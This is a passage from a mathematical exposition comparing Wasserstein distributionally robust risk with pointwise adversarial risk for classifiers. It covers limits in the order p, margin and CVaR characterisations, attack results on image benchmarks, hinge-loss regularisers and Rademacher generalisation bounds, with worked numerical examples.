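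For the lower bound, we choose for each point a destination within distance $t$ whose loss is arbitrarily close to the worst in that range. We move a share $(\varepsilon/t)^p$ of the point's weight there and leave the rest in place. The average $p$-th power of the distance moved is at most $(\varepsilon/t)^p\,t^p=\varepsilon^p$, so the new distribution is within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The weight that moves contributes $(\varepsilon/t)^pR_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)$ to the expected loss, up to an arbitrarily small error. We can pick the destinations one by one for a finite sample, but for a general distribution the choice must also be measurable. Pydi and Jog obtain a measurable transport map when the loss is upper semicontinuous.

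Now let $p$ grow. For a fixed $t>\varepsilon$ the term $(\varepsilon/t)^p$ vanishes, so the upper bound falls to $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)$. This holds for every $t>\varepsilon$, so the limit of $R_p(\varepsilon)$ is at most the limit of $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)$ as $t$ falls to $\varepsilon$. The lower bound needs more care, because for a fixed $t$ it vanishes too. We therefore let $t$ approach $\varepsilon$ as $p$ grows, for example by setting $t=\varepsilon(1+1/p^2)$. Then $(\varepsilon/t)^p=(1+1/p^2)^{-p}$ tends to 1, and the lower bound tends to the same limit as the upper one. Hence

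$$\lim_{p\to\infty}R_p(\varepsilon)=\lim_{t\downarrow\varepsilon}R_{\mathrm{adv}}(t).$$

For the four points, the best choice of $t$ at each order gives these bounds:

| Order $p$ | Lower bound | $R_p(0.1)$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.594 | 0.694 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

The upper bound is nearly exact from order 4 on, because the budget then runs out at the second point and the excess over the adversarial risk is almost exactly $(0.1/0.15)^p$. This excess shrinks geometrically because no point lies between 0.1 and 0.15. Without such a gap, convergence is much slower. If the distances are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the adversarial risk at radius 0.1 is 0.1, but $R_{10}$ is 0.153 and $R_{100}$ is still 0.107. An excess remains at order 100, even though an attacker can hardly exceed the radius,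 because many points lie just beyond it.

The upper bound also gives the adversarial radius comparable to a given order, for any model and data. At order 49, $R_p(\varepsilon)$ is at most $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(1.1\,\varepsilon)+0.01$. Keeping the added term at 0.01 requires a radius of $t=10\varepsilon$ at order 2 and $t=100\varepsilon$ at order 1.

The proof needs a bounded loss, because otherwise the few points that move far could add any amount to the risk. The squared error of linear regression is unbounded, but its Wasserstein risk also falls continuously to the adversarial risk as the order increases from 2.

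### The exception at a jump

The limit is the adversarial risk at radii just above $\varepsilon$, which may differ from the risk at $\varepsilon$ itself. For example, if all the probability is at 0 on a line and the classifier errs only where $|x|>\varepsilon$, no movement of size $\varepsilon$ or less causes an error, so the adversarial risk is 0. At a finite order $p$, an attacker can move a share $(\varepsilon/D)^p$ of the probability to any point $D>\varepsilon$. This share approaches 1 as $D$ falls to $\varepsilon$, so $R_p(\varepsilon)=1$ for every finite $p$, even though the risk at infinite order is 0.

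This happens even though the balls themselves converge. Kuhn and colleagues prove a result of Givens and Shortt from 1984 that $W_p(P,Q)$ rises to $W_\infty(P,Q)$ as $p$ grows, so a distribution lies in the infinite-order ball exactly when it lies in the ball of every finite order. But the worst distribution can change with the order. In the example, each finite-order ball contains distributions with almost all their weight just beyond $\varepsilon$, and none of those distributions lies in all the balls.

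The jump cannot occur if the loss is upper semicontinuous and closed balls in the input space are compact. Fix a data point and let the radii $t_k$ fall to $\varepsilon$. For each $k$, choose a destination within $t_k$ of the point so that the losses at these destinations approach the limit of the worst losses. The destinations all lie in one compact ball, so a subsequence converges to a point at most $\varepsilon$ from the data point. By upper semicontinuity, the loss there is at least the limit of the losses along the subsequence. The worst loss within $t_k$ therefore falls to the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ at every data point. Because the losses are bounded, their averages converge too, and $R_p(\varepsilon)$ tends to $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$.

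Closed balls in $\mathbb{R}^d$ are compact, so for a classifier with continuous scores the exception disappears once ties count as errors. In infinitely many dimensions it can still occur under this convention. Suppose all the data lie at the origin and the errors are single points at distances $\varepsilon+1,\ \varepsilon+\tfrac12,\ \varepsilon+\tfrac13,\dots$, each along a different axis. The error region is closed and its distance from the origin is $\varepsilon$, but it contains no point at that distance, so the adversarial risk is again 0 while $R_p(\varepsilon)=1$.

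### Distances, tails and margins

Ho-Nguyen and Wright use the distances to study which classifier a learner would choose by minimising $R_1$. They call a point's distance to the error region its *margin*. Their main tool is *conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. For a share $\rho$ and margins $D$, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(D)$ is the average of the smallest margins, taken over a share $\rho$ of the probability. They prove that, for $0<\rho<1$,

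$$R_1(\varepsilon)\le\rho\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\rho\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(D)\ge\varepsilon .$$

The product $\rho\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(D)$ is the transport cost of moving the nearest share $\rho$ of the probability mass into the error region. For the four points and $\rho=0.75$, the three smallest margins average 0.133, so the cost is $0.75\times0.133=0.1$. This equals the radius, which agrees with $R_1(0.1)=0.75$.

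A classifier therefore minimises $R_1(\varepsilon)$ exactly when it maximises $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(D)$, where $\rho$ is the lowest achievable value of $R_1(\varepsilon)$. Minimising the order-1 risk pushes the vulnerable points as a group away from the error region, whereas adversarial risk depends only on how many points lie within $\varepsilon$ of it.

At small radii the group contains only the nearest point. Let $\rho^*$ be the lowest error rate that any available classifier achieves on the unperturbed sample, and let $\gamma^*$ be the largest margin that a classifier with this error rate can give its nearest correctly classified point. For $n$ equally weighted points and $\varepsilon<\gamma^*/n$, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the lowest achievable $R_1(\varepsilon)$ is $\rho^*+\varepsilon/\gamma^*$. The classifiers that achieve it are those with the maximum margin $\gamma^*$. By contrast,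 if some classifier separates the sample perfectly, every perfect classifier with a margin above $\varepsilon$ has an adversarial risk of 0, so minimising adversarial risk may produce a margin well below $\gamma^*$.

Compare the classifier from the running example with a second one whose decision boundary is at distance 0.1 from all four points. At radius 0.01 both have zero adversarial risk, but the order-1 risk is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, because the second has the larger minimum margin. At radius 0.08 the two risks favour different classifiers. The adversarial risk is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second, while the order-1 risk is 0.65 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The second classifier has no points within 0.08 of its boundary, but it also lacks the more distant points that keep the first's order-1 risk lower.

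The condition $\varepsilon<\gamma^*/n$ is severe, since with 10,000 points the radius must be less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum margin. Using the $p$-th power of distance in the same theorem relaxes the condition to $\varepsilon<\gamma^*n^{-1/p}$. For the same 10,000 points, this bound is a hundredth of the maximum margin at order 2 and about 40% of it at order 10. The preference for a maximum margin therefore holds over a wider range of radii as the order grows, although it can vanish at infinite order.

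For linear classifiers, minimising $R_1$ amounts to minimising $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ plus the average *ramp loss*, which is the hinge loss capped at 1. Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested a smoothed version on 10,000 training points in ten dimensions. They flipped the labels of about 5, 10 or 15% of the points and moved those points farther from the true boundary. The hinge-loss classifier's test error rose sharply, while the ramp-loss classifier's was much more stable. Both objectives had the same penalty on the weights, so the advantage came from the cap, which stops a mislabelled point from dominating the average. The experiment therefore supports using a bounded loss but isn't evidence that the Wasserstein radius helps.

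### Error rates of trained networks

The exact distance from an image to the error region is hard to compute for a neural network. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, estimate it by following the gradient towards the strongest rival labels until the network misclassifies the image, then repeatedly halving the last step to get close to the boundary. A linear program then divides the shared budget among the images. They also tried candidates from several existing attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, that they found for one network on each of three image benchmarks. The radius limits the change in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

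| Benchmark and radius | No attack | Order ∞ | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 85 | 56 | 25 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 53 | 25 | 3 | 0 |

Every attack gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better search may find nearer errors. An earlier order-2 attack by Bai and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 47%, while the new one reduced it to 25%. Splitting images can't explain a difference that large in a test set of 10,000. The new method finds nearer errors and is better at choosing which images to move.

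Bai and colleagues had already found that an attacker can easily waste a shared budget. They attacked leading robust networks for CIFAR-10, whose average accuracy under a strong pointwise attack at radius 8/255 was 58%. An order-2 attack guided by a standard attack loss reduced average accuracy only to 79%, even though an order-2 attacker can do everything a pointwise attacker can. When they set the loss to zero on images the network already misclassified, accuracy fell to 45%. The knapsack rule would lead us to expect this, since a misclassified image is already in the error region and any budget spent on it is wasted.

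The choice of loss also matters when comparing models. Le and colleagues prove that, at every order from 1 to infinity, a loss always ranks classifiers by their robust error rates only if it is a positive multiple of the 0–1 loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, does not have this form, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For example, suppose there are two possible labels, and 100 points that are far apart all have the same one. One classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.501 everywhere, so it never errs and its loss is 0.691. Another gives it exactly 0.5 around 99 of the points, which counts as an error, and nearly 1 around the last, so its average loss is 0.686. If the points are far enough apart, an attacker can barely raise this average, so the classifier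 that errs on 99% of the points has the lower robust loss. Results about robust error rates therefore may not hold for the losses used in training.

### Whether rare long moves should count

In the four-point example, two thirds of the order-1 risk comes from points at distances 0.15 and 0.2, which an attacker limited to 0.1 per input cannot reach. These errors are irrelevant if the threat is someone who alters every image too slightly for a person to notice. Khim and Loh find distributional robustness conservative in this setting.

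A more basic objection is that a long move may change the correct answer. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right, but this counts as an error in the robust risk because the label stays fixed. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no pixel can change by more than 1, so an attacker can replace a share of at least $\varepsilon^p$ of the images with any others. At a radius of 8/255 this share is 3.1% at order 1 and 0.1% at order 2, so the objection is strongest at order 1. An efficient attacker would use the budget on nearer errors first, but at order 1 the budget may also allow moves that change the content of an image.

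Adversarial risk, however, counts only perturbations within a radius that is often somewhat arbitrary, so a low risk at radius 0.1 provides no guarantee at 0.2. In the example it jumps from 0.25 to 0.5 when the radius reaches 0.15. A finite-order risk has no such jumps at positive radii, because it is concave in $\varepsilon^p$. It also bounds the adversarial risk at larger radii. Rearranging the lower bound above gives $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)\le(t/\varepsilon)^pR_p(\varepsilon)$, so if $R_2(0.1)$ is 0.01, the adversarial risk at radius 0.2 is at most 0.04.

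Another reason to count long moves, given by Bai and colleagues, is that the sample may describe the world poorly. They connect distributional attacks with *Knightian uncertainty*, the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can reliably express as probabilities. A few future inputs may be unlike anything in the sample. Even one rare group of such inputs can put the true distribution far from the sample's at infinite order, while the distance at order 1 or 2 remains small.

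The better choice therefore depends on what the radius represents. If it limits what an attacker can do to each input, adversarial risk measures the threat exactly, and a finite order also counts errors that the attacker cannot cause. If the radius represents uncertainty about the data, a limit on every move is hard to justify, and the calculation should include rare long moves. Order 2 is then often easier to defend than order 1, because doubling the length of a move quarters the share of the data that can move that far under order 2, but only halves it under order 1.

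## A linear classifier with hinge loss

Unlike the 0–1 loss, the hinge loss keeps growing as an input moves deeper into the error region, so an attacker may want to move an input that the classifier already gets wrong. For a linear classifier $f(x)=\theta^\top x+b$ with labels $+1$ and $-1$, both the adversarial regulariser and the order-1 regulariser have exact formulas. The adversarial regulariser depends on how many data points have low scores, whereas the order-1 regulariser is $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ for every data set, provided that inputs can move without limit.

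### How an attack lowers the score

Let $u=yf(x)$ be the *signed score* of a data point. When the classifier is right, $u$ is positive and equals $\|\theta\|_*$ times the distance to the decision boundary. Many papers call $u$ the margin, a word used above for the distance. The hinge loss is $\max\{0,1-u\}$.

Khim and Loh shift the attack from the input to the classifier. Their *supremum transform* replaces $f$ by

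$$\Psi f(x,y)=-y\sup_{\|w\|\le\varepsilon}(-y)f(x+w),$$

which is the lowest score within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ if the label is $+1$, and the highest if it is $-1$. Nobody could use $\Psi f$ to classify, since it takes the label as an input, but it simplifies the analysis. If the loss never rises as the signed score rises, the worst input is the one with the lowest signed score, and

$$\sup_{\|w\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f,(x+w,y)\big)=\ell(\Psi f,z).$$

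The adversarial risk of $f$ is therefore the ordinary risk of $\Psi f$.

For a linear classifier, an attacker can change $\theta^\top w$ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ in either direction, so

$$\Psi f(x,y)=\theta^\top x+b-y\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|_* .$$

Multiplying by $y$ turns the signed score $u$ into $u-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. Every point loses the same amount, and the attacker can even use one movement $w$ for all points labelled $+1$ and its opposite for all points labelled $-1$. The adversarial hinge loss is

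$$\max\{0,\;1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*-u\},$$

the ordinary hinge loss with a stricter threshold. To avoid any loss, a point now needs a signed score of $1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ instead of 1.

Let $S(t)$ be the share of data points with a signed score below $t$. As the threshold rises from 1 to $1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, the average loss grows at a rate equal to the share of points below the current threshold. The exact adversarial regulariser is therefore

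$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)-R_{\mathrm{adv}}(0)=\int_1^{1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*}S(t)\,dt .$$

Since $S$ never decreases, the integral lies between two simple bounds, which Khim and Loh prove by cases:

$$\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,S(1)\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)-R_{\mathrm{adv}}(0)\;\le\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,S\big(1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big).$$

The upper bound is the penalty in their risk bound. It vanishes only when every point is correctly classified and at least $\varepsilon+1/\|\theta\|_*$ from the boundary. They remark that it vanishes if the classifier gets all perturbed points right, but that condition is too weak. A point with a lowered signed score of 0.5 is on the right side of the boundary, but its hinge loss is positive, so it counts towards the share.

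### The order-1 penalty

At order 1 the regulariser is

$$R_1(\varepsilon)-R_1(0)=\varepsilon\|\theta\|_* .$$

The Lipschitz constant of the hinge loss rules out a larger penalty. As with other convex losses, an attacker can come arbitrarily close to the limit by moving a small share $q$ of the probability a distance $\varepsilon/q$ in the steepest direction. If the share comes from a point with signed score $u$, and $q$ is small enough for the moved share to have a positive loss, the average loss rises by

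$$\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*-q\max\{0,\,u-1\}.$$

The second term is the part of the movement wasted crossing the region where the loss is zero. It vanishes as $q$ shrinks, however high the signed score was at the start. If some point has a signed score of 1 or less, the attacker can move that point without waste and attain the full penalty.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, derive the same result from the dual formula, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of movement. If $\lambda$ is below $\|\theta\|_*$, the net gain from a move can grow without bound, and if $\lambda$ is at least $\|\theta\|_*$, no move gives a net gain. The smallest admissible penalty is therefore $\lambda=\|\theta\|_*$, which makes the budget term $\lambda\varepsilon$ equal to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. Their theorem requires the slope of the loss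 to approach its maximum as the score goes to infinity in both directions. The hinge loss, which they list as an example, fails this condition because it is flat at high signed scores. But their proof needs the condition in only one direction, because the attacker chooses which way to move.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, had found the same kind of penalty for convex losses. Their attacks on linear regression also take all the probability mass they move from a single training point.

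Statisticians have long added a norm of the weights to the training loss to prevent overfitting. These results give that practice a new interpretation, in which the norm is the dual of the norm that measures movement and its coefficient is the radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find it counterintuitive that, with labels fixed, every distribution in the ball has exactly the labels of the training sample, as if there were no uncertainty about outputs. Gao and colleagues reply that this is reasonable for tasks such as image recognition, where the training labels are correct.

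The formula can also hold when the attacker can change labels, if each change uses enough of the transport budget. Suppose changing a label uses as much of the budget as moving an input by $\kappa$. Relabelling a point with signed score 2 raises its hinge loss from 0 to 3. If $\|\theta\|_*=2$, moving an input by $\kappa$ raises its loss by at most $2\kappa$. For $\kappa\ge1.5$, relabelling such a point is no better than moving an input that already has a positive loss, so the penalty remains $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. For smaller $\kappa$, the attacker prefers to relabel and the penalty is larger.

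### When a good robust classifier exists

Replacing the share $S(1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)$ with 1 in the upper bound on the adversarial penalty gives the order-1 penalty, as Khim and Loh point out in their Remark 3. They conclude that the order-1 penalty is a loose bound for the adversarial problem when a good robust linear classifier exists, because the share is then small. The order-1 penalty is still exact as a formula for the order-1 risk.

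The difference is greatest on data that a linear classifier can separate with room to spare. Suppose that some classifier gets every training point right and that its nearest point is at a distance $\gamma>\varepsilon$ from the boundary. Multiplying $\theta$ and $b$ by a positive constant changes no prediction, so we can choose the scale such that $\|\theta\|_*=1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. Every signed score is then at least

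$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-\varepsilon}=1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*,$$

and the adversarial risk is zero. The order-1 risk of a classifier that separates the data cannot be zero. To have no ordinary loss at all, the classifier needs $\|\theta\|_*\ge1/\gamma$, so its order-1 risk is at least $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

If all points are exactly 0.5 from the boundary and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversarial risk falls to zero once $\|\theta\|_*$ reaches 2.5. The order-1 risk is lowest at $\|\theta\|_*=2$, where it is 0.2. Both scales give the same predictions, so a larger penalty does not necessarily change them. Part of its effect may be only to keep the scores small.

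The penalties are equal if every signed score is at most 1, because $S(t)$ is then 1 over the whole range of the integral. This happens when the weights are very small, or when the classifier is so poor that no point lies beyond the margin on the correct side.

Khim and Loh propose two ways to train a robust linear classifier. The first minimises the average adversarial hinge loss, which is a convex problem. The second minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. This multiple should be the share of points with low scores, which depends on the classifier, so they solve the problem for each possible share $0,\,1/n,\,2/n,\dots,1$ and keep the best result. As printed, their objective sums the losses instead of averaging them, which makes the penalty too weak by a factor of $n$. With averaged losses, the problem for a share of $1$ is exactly order-1 robust training.

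### Ten points at every order

Suppose there are ten equally weighted points, nine with signed score 2 and one with signed score 0.9, and that $\|\theta\|_*=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Only the last point has a positive hinge loss, so the ordinary risk is $0.1/10=0.01$.

An attacker with a separate budget for each input lowers every signed score by 0.2. Nine scores fall to 1.8, where the hinge loss is still zero, and the tenth falls to 0.7, where the loss is 0.3. The adversarial risk is $0.3/10=0.03$. Khim and Loh's upper and lower bounds on the penalty are both $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, so they are exact here.

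With a shared budget of order $p$, the attacker can leave the nine safe points alone and move the tenth by

$$T=0.1\times10^{1/p}.$$

This movement satisfies $T^p/10=\varepsilon^p$, so it uses the whole budget. It raises the tenth point's loss by $2T$ and the average loss by $0.2T$, so $R_p(0.1)$ is at least $0.01+0.02\times10^{1/p}$.

The dual formula shows that no attack does better. At order 1, the price $\lambda=2$ gives an upper bound of $0.2+0.01=0.21$, which matches. For $p>1$, set the price to $\lambda=2/(pT^{p-1})$. The best move for the tenth point is then $T$, and its loss minus the price of the move is

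$$0.1+2T-\lambda T^p=0.1+2T\Big(1-\frac1p\Big).$$

A safe point must move 0.5 before its loss begins to rise. Its net gain from any move that makes its loss positive is at most $2T(1-1/p)-1$, which is negative because $2T(1-1/p)$ is never more than 0.32. It should therefore stay where it is. The budget itself costs $\lambda\varepsilon^p=0.2T/p$. The total is

$$\frac{0.2T}{p}+\frac1{10}\Big(0.1+2T\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)\Big)=0.01+0.2T,$$

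which equals the risk that the attack achieves. Therefore, for every $p$ from 1 to infinity,

$$R_p(0.1)=0.01+0.02\times10^{1/p}.$$

| Order $p$ | Distance moved by the tenth point | Penalty | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| ∞ | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The penalty in the table is $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ times the share of vulnerable points raised to the power $1/p^*$, where $p^*$ is the conjugate order. The penalty is therefore proportional to the share at infinite order, proportional to its square root at order 2, and independent of it at order 1. If one point in ten is vulnerable, the order-2 penalty is almost a third of the order-1 penalty. For any data set, moving all points with positive loss by the same distance shows that the penalty is at least $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*S(1)^{1/p^*}$.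 It may be larger if safe points are close enough to the threshold to be worth moving.

Suppose the tenth point also has a signed score of 2, so that all ten are safe. The ordinary and adversarial risks are both zero, while the order-1 risk is 0.2. At order 2, the best attack moves 1% of the probability by a distance of 1, which lowers its signed score to 0 and produces a risk of 0.01. The insensitivity to the data is therefore specific to order 1. At order 2, the distance that points must first move through a region of zero loss limits the risk an attacker can produce.

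### Which assumptions the norm penalty needs

The order-1 attack moves a little probability very far, so its penalty depends on what happens far from the data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues allow the learner to restrict the inputs to a known range, such as the permitted intensities of a pixel, which can reduce the penalty. In the first ten-point example, suppose the range stops every input from moving more than 0.5 in the harmful direction. The tenth point's loss can then rise by at most 1, and the safe points can reach the threshold but not cross it. The order-1 penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and half of the budget goes unused.

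A cap on the loss has a similar effect. The ramp loss has the same Lipschitz constant as the hinge loss but never exceeds 1, so its order-1 penalty can't equal $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ when that number is above 1. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) point out in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* that a Lipschitz condition alone does not establish the equality. The loss must also come close to its maximum rate of increase over the moves available to the attacker.

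The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-u})$ meets this condition, so its order-1 penalty is also $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. Its adversarial penalty is never zero, because the loss has nonzero slope everywhere. For the original ten points, the adversarial penalty is about 0.030, compared with 0.020 for the hinge loss. The order-1 penalty is 0.2 for both losses, so it is conservative for the logistic loss too.

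For higher orders, Chu and colleagues find an equally simple formula when the loss is a matching power. At order 2 this covers the squared hinge loss, for which

$$R_2(\varepsilon)=\Big(\sqrt{R_2(0)}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2 .$$

If some points have a positive loss, the attacker attains this value by moving each of them a distance proportional to its hinge loss. For the ten points, the ordinary risk with squared hinge loss is 0.001, the adversarial risk is 0.009 and the order-2 risk is 0.054. At order 2, the norm now has its full weight, whereas for the plain hinge loss it was multiplied by the square root of the vulnerable share. The order and the loss together therefore determine whether a penalty is independent of the data.

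### A bound on new data

The supremum transform also yields a guarantee for new data, because any bound on the ordinary risk of $\Psi f$ is a bound on the adversarial risk of $f$. In their Corollary 1, Khim and Loh consider linear classifiers whose weights have Euclidean length at most $M$ and dual norm at most $M_*$, on inputs of Euclidean length at most $R$. For the hinge loss, their bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such classifier satisfies

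$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,1-u_i\}}_{\text{sample loss}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,S_n\big(1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)}_{\text{sample penalty}}+\frac{2MR}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_*}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $S_n$ is the share measured on the sample, and the risk on the left is for new data. The third term is twice the Rademacher complexity bound for ordinary linear functions. The fourth is the complexity the attack adds, and the last accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ removes the second and fourth terms and leaves a standard bound.

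The fourth term comes from the part of $\Psi f$ that depends on the norm. When the functions $\Psi f$ try to fit random signs $\sigma_i$, this part contributes at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_\theta\|\theta\|_*\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\Big]\le\frac{\varepsilon M_*}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max\Big\{0,\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\Big\}\Big]\le\frac{\varepsilon M_*}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The attack shifts every signed score by the same amount, so it adds only one adjustable number, the norm. The attack's effect on the complexity therefore depends on the random signs only through their sum, which is typically of size $\sqrt n$. The generalisation bound contains twice the complexity, so the attack adds a term of $\varepsilon M_*/\sqrt n$ to the bound.

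Khim and Loh's proof covers only the hinge loss capped at 1, because the standard theorem behind the bound requires a loss between 0 and 1. The left-hand side should therefore be the adversarial risk for the capped loss. That risk is still an upper bound on the adversarial error rate, because the capped loss is 1 at every error. The proof also omits the intercept $b$ when it computes the complexity. If $|b|\le B$, including it adds at most $2B/\sqrt n$ to the bound.

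Suppose an attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1, and let $n=10{,}000$, $M=M_*=2$, $R=1$, $b=0$ and $\delta=0.05$. If the signed scores occur in the same proportions as in the ten-point example, the five terms are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.002 and 0.041. They sum to 0.113, so with 95% confidence, an attacker can cause an error on at most about 11% of new inputs. The attack accounts for 0.022 of the bound, of which only 0.002 is additional estimation error.

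### How the number of inputs enters

The constant $M_*$ can be much larger than $M$. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which can be $\sqrt d$ times their Euclidean length in $d$ dimensions. So if we only know that the Euclidean length is at most $M$, $M_*$ can be as large as $\sqrt d\,M$.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) show in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that this factor is not an artefact of the proof. They study attacks on every coordinate and prove upper and lower bounds on the complexity that match up to a constant. The complexity is also never smaller with an attack than without one.

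Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend the result to other attacks. Write $\|v\|_r=(\sum_j|v_j|^r)^{1/r}$, with $\|v\|_\infty$ for the largest absolute coordinate. Let the attacker be limited by $\|w\|_r\le\varepsilon$ and the weights by $\|\theta\|_k\le M$, and let

$$D=\max\big\{1,\;d^{\,1-1/r-1/k}\big\}.$$

This $D$ is the largest dual norm that weights with $\|\theta\|_k\le1$ can have. If $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the class and $\hat{\mathfrak R}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the complexity of the worst-case signed scores, then

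$$\max\Big\{\hat{\mathfrak R},\;\frac{\varepsilon MD}{2\sqrt{2n}}\Big\}\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}_{\mathrm{adv}}\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}+\frac{\varepsilon MD}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The upper bound is at most about 2.4 times the lower bound and follows from the same calculation as Khim and Loh's. For the lower bound, Awasthi and colleagues use the symmetry of the random signs and of the class. The adversarial complexity is the expected supremum of a data term minus a norm term, and by symmetry it does not change if either term changes sign. Averaging two versions whose norm terms have opposite signs cancels those terms, which shows that the complexity is at least the expected supremum of the data term alone. Cancelling the data terms instead shows that it is also at least the expected supremum of the norm term alone.

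For images of 784 pixels, the factor takes these values:

| Limit on the attack | Limit on the weights | Factor $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each pixel ($r=\infty$) | Euclidean length ($k=2$) | 28 |
| Change in each pixel ($r=\infty$) | Sum of absolute weights ($k=1$) | 1 |
| Euclidean length ($r=2$) | Euclidean length ($k=2$) | 1 |
| Euclidean length ($r=2$) | Largest absolute weight ($k=\infty$) | 28 |

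In the numerical example above, allowing the attacker to change every pixel by 0.1 while keeping only the Euclidean limit $M=2$ would increase the fourth term from 0.002 to 0.056. The sample penalty could rise much more. If the classifier's dual norm is 56 instead of 2, the threshold for a safe signed score rises from 1.2 to 6.6. Every sample point then falls below that threshold, and the penalty rises from 0.02 to 5.6, which makes the bound useless.

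The factor disappears if $1/r+1/k\ge1$, which includes the case where the learner limits the dual norm itself. Awasthi and colleagues therefore suggest regularising with the dual of the attacker's norm, which is also the norm in the order-1 penalty. So order-1 training penalises the quantity that controls the extra estimation error of adversarial risk, even though its penalty is a loose bound on adversarial risk.

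The suggestion has some experimental support. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits against attacks on every pixel. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights reduced the gap between adversarial performance on training and test data, and the gap grew with the number of input dimensions. However, a limit of 2 on this sum excludes many more classifiers than a limit of 2 on the Euclidean length of the weights, because the sum is 28 times the length when a classifier spreads its weight evenly over 784 pixels. The lower bounds also concern the scores before the loss is applied, and a loss that is flat over most of the relevant range can generalise better than the complexity of the scores suggests.

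### A penalty that needs no estimation

For order 1 the attack adds no estimation error at all. Let the inputs in the data have length at most $R$, but let the attacker move them anywhere. The penalty $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ depends only on the classifier, so it is the same whether the reference distribution is the sample $P_n$ or the distribution $P$ that generated it. Subtracting one robust risk from the other cancels it:

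$$R_1(\varepsilon;P)-R_1(\varepsilon;P_n)=R_1(0;P)-R_1(0;P_n).$$

The robust risk therefore differs between new data and the sample by the same amount as the ordinary risk does. This holds at every radius and for every linear classifier, including one trained on the sample.

The adversarial penalty lacks this property because it depends on the share of points with low signed scores, which the learner has to estimate. Suppose that, as before, a tenth of the sample has signed score 0.9 and the rest has signed score 2, but that the true proportion with the low score is a fifth. The adversarial penalty is then 0.02 on the sample and 0.04 on new data, while the order-1 penalty is 0.2 on both.

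To compare complete bounds, we use the uncapped hinge loss, because a cap would change the order-1 penalty. With $M=2$, $R=1$ and the other numbers as before, the ordinary hinge loss is at most 3 and the adversarial hinge loss is at most 3.2. The last term of the bound is proportional to the maximum loss.

| Part of the bound | Adversarial risk | Order-1 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the sample | 0.010 | 0.010 |
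| Penalty on the sample | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Complexity of linear functions | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Extra complexity from the attack | 0.002 | 0 |
| Allowance for an unlucky sample | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.202 | 0.372 |

Order-1 robustness has the larger penalty and the larger total, but its estimation error is 0.162 instead of 0.172.

A learner who cares only about adversarial risk could use the full norm penalty to avoid the extra complexity term. No attack within $\varepsilon$ raises the capped hinge loss by more than $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, so adding this amount to an ordinary generalisation bound gives a valid adversarial one. Khim and Loh's bound is lower whenever

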